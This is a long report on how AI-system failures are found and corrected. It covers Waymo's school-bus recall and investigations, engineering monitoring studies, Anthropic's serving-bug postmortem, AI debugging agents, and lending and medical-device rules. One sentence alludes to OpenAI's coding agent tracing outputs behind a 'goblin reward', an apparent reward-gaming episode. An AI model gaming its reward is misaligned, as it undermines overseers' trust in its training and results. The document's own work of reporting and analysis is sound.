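On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta on the same date. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. This description differs from Waymo's, and it is unclear whether they refer to the same event.

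NHTSA thought other incidents had very likely occurred, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Waymo was already measuring how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. But its engineers identified the cause in October, the same month the investigation began. The public chronology does not show whether Waymo would have acted as quickly without the publicity.

On 24 November, a week after the hotfix had reached every car, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one.

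Waymo owns all the recalled cars and had already updated their software, so it had nobody to notify and didn't need to bring any cars in for repair. The recall still put the defect, its cause and the remedy on the public record, so others can check whether the remedy worked. A software fault can affect a whole fleet at once, unlike a faulty brake part, which may affect only some of the cars in a recall. Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the same software.

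The remedy in the report for the December recall is the update that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November. Some later accounts treat the update and the recall as two separate repairs. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, counts the recall as a second failed fix.

### Why Waymo counted 12 and Austin counted 19

Austin's school district had cameras on its buses and kept its own count of illegal passes. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since the school year began. Five of these passes happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

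In its recall report three weeks later, Waymo listed 12 citations, or traffic tickets, related to the bug, all issued for events between 25 September and 14 November. The two totals measure different things:

- **The cause.** Austin counted every illegal pass, while Waymo counted only those it attributed to the faulty interaction.
- **The period.** Austin's average of 1.5 passes a week implies that its count began in late August, several weeks before most cars had the new release.
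- **The place.** Austin counted only its own buses. Waymo's figure had no such limit, although its report does not break the 12 down by city.

The five passes after 5 November are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because Waymo began installing it that day and took 12 days to finish. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo attributed a 14 November citation to the original bug.

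By 1 December the district had issued its 20th citation, a spokesperson told CBS News, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. Waymo's list had only 12 citations, so it left out at least eight of the district's 20, even if all 12 came from Austin. The cars in the omitted cases must have passed buses for other reasons, or for reasons that Waymo had not yet established.

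Koopman had a similar objection to Waymo's explanation. In many of the videos, the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, while the recall report describes a car that yields and then moves off. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, also said that some cars did not stop before they passed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Koopman speculated that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions. He expects such systems to do well in ordinary traffic but be hard to correct in edge cases. The recall report mentions only the change in prediction.

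Atlanta's records may also be evidence of an older problem. Education Week (2026) reported that the city's schools had recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses nine times since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any incidents that happened in May.

### Tests with real buses, and more passes

On 5 December Waymo announced it would file the recall. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

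Early that month the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed another two or three violations afterwards. By mid-January the district's count of violations had reached 24.

Koopman quotes a Waymo statement that described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help if the software was having trouble recognising that a bus's signals were active, but would do little to fix the bug in the recall report, which affected what the software did after a car had started yielding. This suggests, but does not prove, that Waymo was by then working on a second cause.

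A second cause of that kind would also limit the November fix, because the software can prioritize waiting for a bus with active signals only if it detects that the signals are active.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

The best-documented later pass happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based partly on video:

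1. A school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. Three cars driven by people passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus.
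6. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The Waymo car responded correctly at first, and it could have complied with the law by staying where it was. Asking the worker made the outcome depend on one person's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered incorrectly or what the worker could see.

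Remote workers are part of the system that has to work, even if every line of code and every network in the car does its job. Suppose the software refers one in 20 encounters with stopped buses to a worker, and workers wrongly answer "No" to one in 50 of these questions. Then

1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000

so one encounter in a thousand ends in an illegal pass, even if the software makes no mistakes in the other cases. Retraining the networks would lower this figure only if it reduced the number of questions. Waymo could also show workers a better view, ask two of them, or keep the car stationary whenever it has detected a stop arm, whatever the worker says.

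NHTSA had asked Waymo about remote assistance before the January pass, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December. The agency defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". It asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus. It also requested video of any remote help given during an incident.

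NHTSA's request covers any case of a car passing a school bus that is loading, unloading or preparing to do either, whatever the cause. This is much broader than the defect in Waymo's recall report, which does not cover a car that never slows down or one that drives on after a wrong answer from someone in Michigan.

NHTSA also asked Waymo to explain briefly the decisions behind each violation and to show the car's planned path and its predictions of other vehicles' movements beside the video. If this did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. These records could show which of the suspected causes led to a violation. For example, they might show that the software predicted the bus would pull away, and the log of a remote session would show what the worker answered.

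The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. By then the Austin district had reported that a Waymo car had passed another stopped bus, on a special-needs route, on 14 January. Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB's recommendations will not be binding, but they may help other robotaxi companies, which would otherwise learn little about the causes. On 28 January, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into a Waymo car that had struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). That case did not involve passing a school bus.

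### The federal query into the remedy

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, and that it would look for their causes.

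A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing kept both the total number of incidents and the number Waymo had reported confidential. The only public figure in the agency's table is eight citations from Austin.

The hotfix may have made each car less likely to pass stopped school buses, even though NHTSA found that most incidents happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the hotfix reached every car, while nearly a year passed between the hotfix and the query. More incidents could have happened in the longer period even if each car passed buses less often. In Austin's published counts, most passes happened before the hotfix, with 14 of the 24 up to mid-January occurring by about 5 November.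 The majority that NHTSA found must therefore depend on later passes, other cities or Waymo's confidential reports. Still, if the hotfix had ended the behaviour, there would have been almost no later incidents.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company also welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that can be updated.

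Both statements can be true. Waymo's wording suggests that its last citation came in March 2026, about four months after the update, and NHTSA's later incidents may all have happened before April. If so, the cars did improve. Austin's count rose by four between the start of December and mid-January, about one per school week. At that rate, the cars would have passed about 20 more stopped buses in the 20 or so school weeks between the start of April and the query. If there were none, luck is an unlikely explanation, provided that the cars kept driving at those hours and the cameras kept working.

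Austin is a good place to check whether Waymo's robotaxis illegally pass stopped school buses, because all 519 of the school district's buses have cameras. Koopman notes that the reports in Atlanta depended on someone seeing a violation, so a lack of citations there is weaker evidence that the cars are stopping.

The November fix cannot fully explain an improvement that began after March. Waymo has not identified the later change that caused it. The company may have improved the software's recognition of bus signals, changed its instructions to remote workers or kept cars away from some bus routes. The evidence so far is consistent with the November fix having removed the one cause Waymo had described and left at least one other in place.

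### Comparisons with human drivers

In the statement quoted by Koopman, Waymo defended its cars by saying they had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses.

The crash figure is an average over all driving, so it cannot show how the cars behave around school buses. Koopman says a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. A reader replied to his later post that it may be worth accepting a car that is worse in a few edge cases if it saves many lives overall. That would be a strong argument if the only choice were between robotaxis as they are and no robotaxis, but Waymo also had the option of keeping its cars away from school buses until it had fixed the problem.

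Koopman made a rough comparison for school buses alone. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 recorded passes, or 12 per 100 cars. The district issued about 7,000 violations to all drivers in an area with around 700,000 residents and about two cars per household. He put that rate at roughly 1 per 100 cars and concluded that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse.

This comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, because robotaxis drive more than private cars. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles come to about 1,000 miles a week per vehicle, four or five times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from about twelve to one to about three to one. Robotaxis may also meet more school buses per mile, because they drive mostly in the city. But Waymo's 24 passes occurred over five months, while the 7,000 appears to be a yearly total,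 so comparing equal periods would widen the gap again.

A much better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses that end in an illegal pass. In its December request, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. That number and a similar one for human drivers would allow a direct comparison of the two rates. The NTSB's video from 12 January suggests that people also break this rule often, since it shows five human drivers passing the same bus.

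Tickets also affect human drivers and robotaxis differently. A district police official said that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive another ticket. Ticketing one Waymo car does not by itself change the software that every car runs, but a successful update corrects the whole fleet within days.

### Restricting where the cars drive

In its November letter, the Austin district had demanded a simpler remedy, which was for Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo could have done this without knowing what was wrong, and it would have prevented nearly all passes during the school run. Waymo refused the demand, which would also have taken its cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

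Koopman argued for the same principle but gave Waymo more options. He wanted the company to exclude stopped school buses from its cars' operational design domain (the conditions in which they are designed to operate) until the cars could handle them. Waymo could do this by avoiding bus routes and scheduled stops at the relevant times, or by treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The district had used a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the information needed to avoid the buses existed. Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars.

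Waymo did restrict driving in response to other faults in 2026. On 20 April, for example, an empty car approached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving on faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while Waymo developed a final one. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. However, the recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this fault appears to have been long-standing rather than a regression.

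In June Waymo recalled 3,871 units of its driving system because the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid such zones, according to NHTSA's letter to the company, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The law requires Waymo to file eight quarterly reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones, according to the same letter.

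A restriction protects people only while it is in force and covers the dangerous situation. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Either the June restriction had never covered all freeway driving, or Waymo had relaxed it before the cars could reliably avoid closed lanes. On 10 November, a Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock.

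California's Department of Motor Vehicles then ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo soon stopped freeway rides everywhere (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026). At the end of November, it filed a new recall for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the interim remedy was again to keep them off freeways.

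Waymo filed another recall for the same 4,488 vehicles that day, because they sometimes failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. As with the school buses, Waymo had already updated the software to correct the fault before it filed the recall. Only later encounters on the road can show whether the cars now stay stopped.

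## How engineers find and fix failures in practice

Waymo and OpenAI explained their failures publicly, under pressure from regulators and users. Engineers fix most faults without publishing anything, so the evidence on how they work comes mainly from interviews. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed recent studies, reports on seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. The participants described real incidents, including how they noticed the problem and found its cause.

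### What teams record

| What teams record | Groups (of 7) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions | 6 | share of positive predictions |
| Inputs as the model receives them | 5 | share of missing values |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 | how often the system intervenes |
| Outcomes afterwards | 4 | share of visitors who buy |
| Speed and health of the model's servers | 3 | delay before an answer |
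| Rules for plausible values | 2 | a user's age is between 18 and 100 |
| A map of the data-processing steps | 2 | which tables feed which features |

Teams rely most on the predictions to detect faults, because a fault almost anywhere earlier in the system can change them. But a holiday or a sales campaign can change them too, and the correct answers that would show whether there is a fault often arrive late or never.

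Sometimes the system's own actions hide what would have happened without them, as hospital treatment hid the danger of asthma. Two teams get around this by not acting on a small share of cases and watching what happens. Two others said regulation or business risk prevented them from doing so.

The teams' records are rarely connected. One participant said their team tracks every version of its settings but does not automatically compare those changes with shifts in the predictions. That team once spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in its data-import program. Another team took months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. A team with a map of its processing steps found a similar fault quickly because the map showed where the amount of data fell.

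Many teams also depend on people outside the team to notice errors. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Leest and colleagues did not inspect dashboards or incident tickets, so their evidence is limited to what participants remembered and chose to report.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, found that software does much of the detecting, but people still do much of the investigating and repairing. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, only nine tested it in live use, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) surveyed developers who build on other companies' models, and 85% agreed that gaps in evaluation and monitoring were a problem.

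### From a complaint to a release

Three other studies help fill in the steps between an alert and a repair. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 18 engineers about their routines for keeping models running. For *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), another 18 practitioners explained how they would check a hypothetical image classifier. *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 100 closed issues from four open-source projects, including the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and scikit-learn. Together, the studies suggest the following sequence, although engineers often skip steps or go back to earlier ones.

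1. **A complaint or alert arrives.** The engineer on call opens a ticket and puts it in a queue, which is often too long to clear. False alarms are a large part of the problem. If a team tracks 200 quantities and each gives a false alarm one day in 100, it gets two a day. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and some teams had begun silencing them.
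2. **Someone reproduces the case.** This means running the same input through the same version of the system. The records of 42 of the 100 issues show someone doing this, though some of the others were requests for new features.
3. **The engineer rules out data and serving errors.** Faulty data was a problem in six of the seven focus groups. In one incident, a model began to handle far fewer requests than usual, and the engineer discovered that one of its features was arriving empty.
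4. **The team groups similar failures.** At one company, three people go through the week's failed predictions together, and analysts then collect more cases like them. People can be good at this. Gao et al. (2023), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, gave users a tool for exploring groups of images, and the groups they found had two to three times the failure rate of those that automatic clustering found.
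5. **Someone forms a guess.** Which groups of cases changed is a useful clue. In one incident, every customer group was affected, some with more false alarms and others with more misses. This suggested a fault inside the system, and the cause was an outage in a service that the model depended on.
6. **The engineer runs the cheapest test of that guess.** If a classifier seems to recognise kitchens by their white surfaces, covering everything that isn't white and running it again takes minutes. Retraining it on other kitchens can take days.
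7. **The team makes the change.** The change is often not to the program's code. Of the 64 issues that concerned machine-learning components, 28 needed changes elsewhere: ten to test or runtime settings, seven to software libraries, five to prompts, three to data and three to training settings.
8. **The team checks for regressions and releases in stages.** Many of the engineers Shankar interviewed add failed cases to the tests for the next version. They then release it to a small share of users first, or run it in shadow mode beside the old one. The title of a 2024 version of the study explains why: *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*.

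Randomness makes faults harder to reproduce and fixes harder to check. In one TensorFlow issue, developers could not tell whether a patch had improved accuracy, because repeated runs gave different results. Adnan and colleagues found that developers handle this by repeating runs with different random starting points and comparing the results statistically. Some fixes worked in small trials but made predictions worse on larger data sets.

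While engineers look for the cause of a failure, they often switch back to an older or simpler model, or add a rule that filters the model's outputs. A customer-service chatbot in Shankar's study sometimes invented opening hours, so its engineers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time. They found such filters more effective than retraining the model to answer correctly.

### Rules of thumb

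"I just sort of poked around until, at some point, I figured [it] out," one engineer told Shankar and colleagues. Others had more definite habits:

- Look first at what changed recently.
- Try changing the data before changing the model.
- Make small changes, so that it is clear which one had an effect.
- Take an alarm more seriously when several signals move together, such as missing values and a shift in predictions.
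- Suspect the data if a model does much worse in use than in testing immediately after its release.

Experience helps because different faults often produce the same symptoms. Most of the bugs described in Shankar's interviews were specific to one company, but engineers isolated nearly all of them by comparing groups of customers or cases. Much of what engineers learn from experience isn't written down, so it is easily lost. One engineer described parts of a system that nobody touched because the person who understood them had left.

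The same habits can misdirect a search. One engineer investigated only when there were "systematic mistakes for a large number of customers". That is sensible when time is short, but it would give a critical edge case the lowest priority. Priority should depend on the harm per error as well as the number of errors.

Balayn and colleagues show that engineers can search for faults in a sensible order and still reach the real one last. Their study used a hypothetical classifier meant to help blind people recognise rooms, which an intern had trained on pictures from the web. The sample images hinted at several faults, such as a television in every living room. Experienced participants first considered the network's design and simple statistics about the data, then the image processing and training settings. They looked closely at the images last, and one explained that there were other things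 to try first. Three-quarters of the participants with medium or high experience did not discuss searching for hidden faults until the interviewer prompted them.

Less experienced participants made a different mistake by focusing on the data because they knew it best. Some assumed that better data would fix every fault.

Only three of the 18 said they would test a guess before acting on it. The others would usually make a change, retrain and see whether the score improved. This can lead them to the wrong cause. Suppose chance alone typically moves a retrained model's accuracy by one percentage point. If an engineer tries five useless changes, the best of the five will often score more than a point above average, and the engineer may conclude that that change fixed the fault.

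An engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues said that people try everything and then "backfit some nice-sounding explanation". The researchers thought such explanations might be harmless if they satisfied customers and helped teams to plan. These explanations are more dangerous after a critical bug, because a team that believes a wrong one will look for similar cases in the wrong place.

None of these studies measured how often a rule of thumb led to the right cause. Balayn's participants talked through a scenario without running any code, and they might test their guesses more often at work.

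### What engineers use explanations for

Saliency maps were almost the only explanation method that Balayn's participants mentioned without prompting. They used the maps in four ways:

- to find features that the model should not be using;
- to judge from the general shape of the maps whether the model had learned anything sensible;
- to make a last check before release;
- to show clients why the model works.

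Most participants used the maps as a last check, which is risky because an engineer who believes the model is ready may take a plausible map as confirmation. In the controlled experiments with planted shortcuts, maps did not reliably reveal a fault that nobody suspected. They are more useful early in the search, when a strange map can suggest a guess to test.

An unexpectedly high score is a reason to inspect a model more closely. The COVID-19 detectors had near-perfect scores on held-out images because they relied on shortcuts. Yet one participant stops looking at saliency maps once a model reaches 99.9% accuracy.

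In the focus groups, teams investigated faults with data statistics, logs and version histories. The list of what they record includes no explanations of individual predictions, though customers sometimes ask for them. An engineer in Shankar's study, who offered customers correlations and conjectures, said, "Do I know why? No idea."

### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model.

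| Fault | Began | What went wrong | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Corrected routing, 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely words probable, such as Thai in an English answer | Rollback, 2 September |
| Word selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes lost the most probable next word | Rollback, 4 September |

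The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. If misrouting made a bad answer ten percentage points more likely, the overall rate of bad answers would have risen by only 0.08 points at first and 1.6 points in the worst hour. But a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

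Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults had different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

The word-selection fault shows how a correct diagnosis can still be incomplete. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that rounded numbers differently and so ranked different words as most probable. In August they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. That method sometimes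 gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

This fault was also hard to reproduce because it could come and go depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

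Nobody could have found any of these faults by studying Claude's weights or corrected them by retraining it, which is a good reason to check data and serving before looking inside a model.

### AI agents as debuggers

AI agents can now do much of this searching. For example, OpenAI's coding agent compared the training outputs that led to the goblin reward. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes agents that read the results of up to 80 automatic checks and produce a ranked list of likely causes and repairs. In a consulting project on photographs of food waste, the tool found that 75% of the labels in the test set never appeared in the training data. This is only one case, and a larger study is planned but not yet done.

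There is more evidence for Plumbline, a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. Such faults are slow to trace by hand. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, cite another company's platform, where diagnosing a serious training failure took 34.7 hours on average. Their agent works through a stricter version of the sequence above:

1. It reads the records of the failed job and forms a guess.
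2. It chooses the cheapest test that could prove the guess wrong, often on one machine instead of many.
3. It repeats this until it has narrowed the fault from the whole job to a component and, if possible, a line of code.
4. It reruns the failed job with one change to confirm the cause or the repair.
5. It proposes a check that would catch the same fault next time.

In September and October 2026 the system found 61 problems while preparing five new models for training with three software frameworks. The agent traced 50 of them to the code. In one case, a job on eight machines had run out of memory. The agent reproduced the error on a single machine in about three minutes and derived a formula that exactly matched all 16 failed memory requests.

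Thirty-two of the problems were silent, meaning that training continued without an error message and the penalty kept falling. In one case, a framework loaded the model gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns of some of its weight matrices swapped. The penalty started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell, so the run looked stable. Checks that compared each part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32.

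Wen and colleagues don't report how many faults the system missed, or how long engineers would have taken to find the ones it found. A person still approves the agent's plans and confirms each problem, though the team is moving towards full automation.

The method also needs a correct reference to compare against. One of the five models had no reference version of its code, so the system could not check that model's layers. No reference of any kind exists for a fault like the pneumonia model's asthma rule.

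## What lenders, device makers and AI providers must record and correct

The engineers in these studies mostly chose what to record. Lenders and medical-device makers have less freedom, and so will many companies that provide AI systems in the European Union once postponed rules take effect. Some rules for these businesses require reasons for a single decision, while others require evidence that a model works or a record of how it has changed.

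### Reasons for refusing a loan

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be factors the lender considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough.

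In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published a circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew that circular (CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*) and a 2023 circular on the sample forms for giving reasons (Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025)). The Act and Regulation B still apply. The law firm Krieg DeVault states in a note on the withdrawal that a lender cannot excuse a breach by arguing that its technology is too opaque to understand.

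With a simple scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The commentary accepts several methods, including using the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for credit history. If all applicants average 35 and 20, the larger shortfall is in income (15 points, against 10 for credit history), but if those who only just passed average 25 and 22, it is in credit history (12 points, against 5 for income).

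In a more complex model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Lenders can then use Shapley values to measure each feature's effect. They start with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, switch that person's features one by one to the refused applicant's values, and record how much the score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of switching.

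Suppose the reference applicant scores 700 and the pass mark is 630. High card balances lower the score by 60, and so does a recent late payment, but the two together still lower it by only 60. A short credit history lowers it by 25. An applicant with all three scores 700 − 60 − 25 = 615 and is refused. High balances lower the score by 60 if they are added before the late payment and by 0 if they are added after it, so their Shapley value is the average, 30.

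A second method starts with the refused applicant, changes one factor to the reference value and measures how far the score rises.

| Factor | Shapley value | Rise if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| High card balances | 30 | 0 |
| Recent late payment | 30 | 0 |
| Short credit history | 25 | 25 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name balances and the late payment if it used Shapley values, which divide up the whole 85-point shortfall. It would name only the short history if it used the second method, which finds the single change that would have won approval (615 + 25 = 640). Both calculations are correct, but an applicant who reads the Shapley reasons and pays off the cards could apply again and still score 615.

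Specific reasons can help applicants correct their records, for example if the late payment was someone else's. They are less useful for finding a systematic bug, because each letter concerns one person and can look sensible on its own.

### What bank supervisors expect

American banks had followed guidance on managing the risks of their models since 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

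The regulators divide validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. When they cannot easily assess the theory behind a model, they may use interpretability measures or compare it with other models.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's outputs with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

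Reviewers should have enough expertise and independence to challenge a model, and enough influence to get it changed. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation. In that case, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the relevant people and consider controls such as restricting its use. If the model later performs differently than expected, the bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it.

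The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year and documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. The new text lets banks decide how often to review their models and calls for "adequate" documentation, which can help staff track recommendations, responses, exceptions and repairs.

The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

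A bank could follow all of this and still miss a bug that harms borrowers. The regulators define model risk as potential financial harm, and they tie the depth of review partly to how much business a model affects. Wrongly refusing a small group of reliable borrowers may cost the bank very little. The bank will not easily find the mistake through outcomes analysis, because people who never got a loan have no repayment record. The pneumonia researchers had the same difficulty with asthma patients whom nobody had treated at home.

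### Planning a device's changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes treats every bug fix as a design change that the maker must document. A fix also needs a new clearance if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse. A fix meant to reduce a known risk therefore probably needs a new clearance, but one that only restores the device's original specifications may not.

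That exception rarely applies to a learned model. If doctors discover that a model has always missed a disease in one group of patients, the model is already in its original state, so correcting the error requires changing the model.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same three main parts as the FDA's December 2024 version:

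1. **The changes.** The maker lists a limited number of specific modifications and the reason for each. The list also states whether software or people will make the changes, how often, and whether every device will get them.
2. **The tests.** For each change, the maker describes the data, the retraining, the measures of performance and the results that count as a pass. It also explains how it will release the update, tell users and monitor the device afterwards.
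3. **The effects.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how it will limit the risks.

In the 2024 text, the FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original matters because ten updates that each lose half a percentage point of accuracy would together lose five points. If a change fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. The FDA also asks how the maker will detect worse performance in subgroups and whether it has a plan to roll back an update.

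One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the monitor to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. A retrained version that passes the planned tests needs no new authorisation. But the maker has to apply again if it wants to advertise that the new version can also predict instability.

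A planned change can also lose its authorisation if the maker departs from the planned method. For example, a maker may retrain ventilator software for patients with a particular condition, as planned, but have to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It then needs a new authorisation. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) warns that departing from an authorised plan may make the device illegal to sell.

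Few makers have such plans, which are optional. Of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease, has used its plan. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and its makers also checked that it was not inferior in subgroups (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*).

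### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of those events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall.

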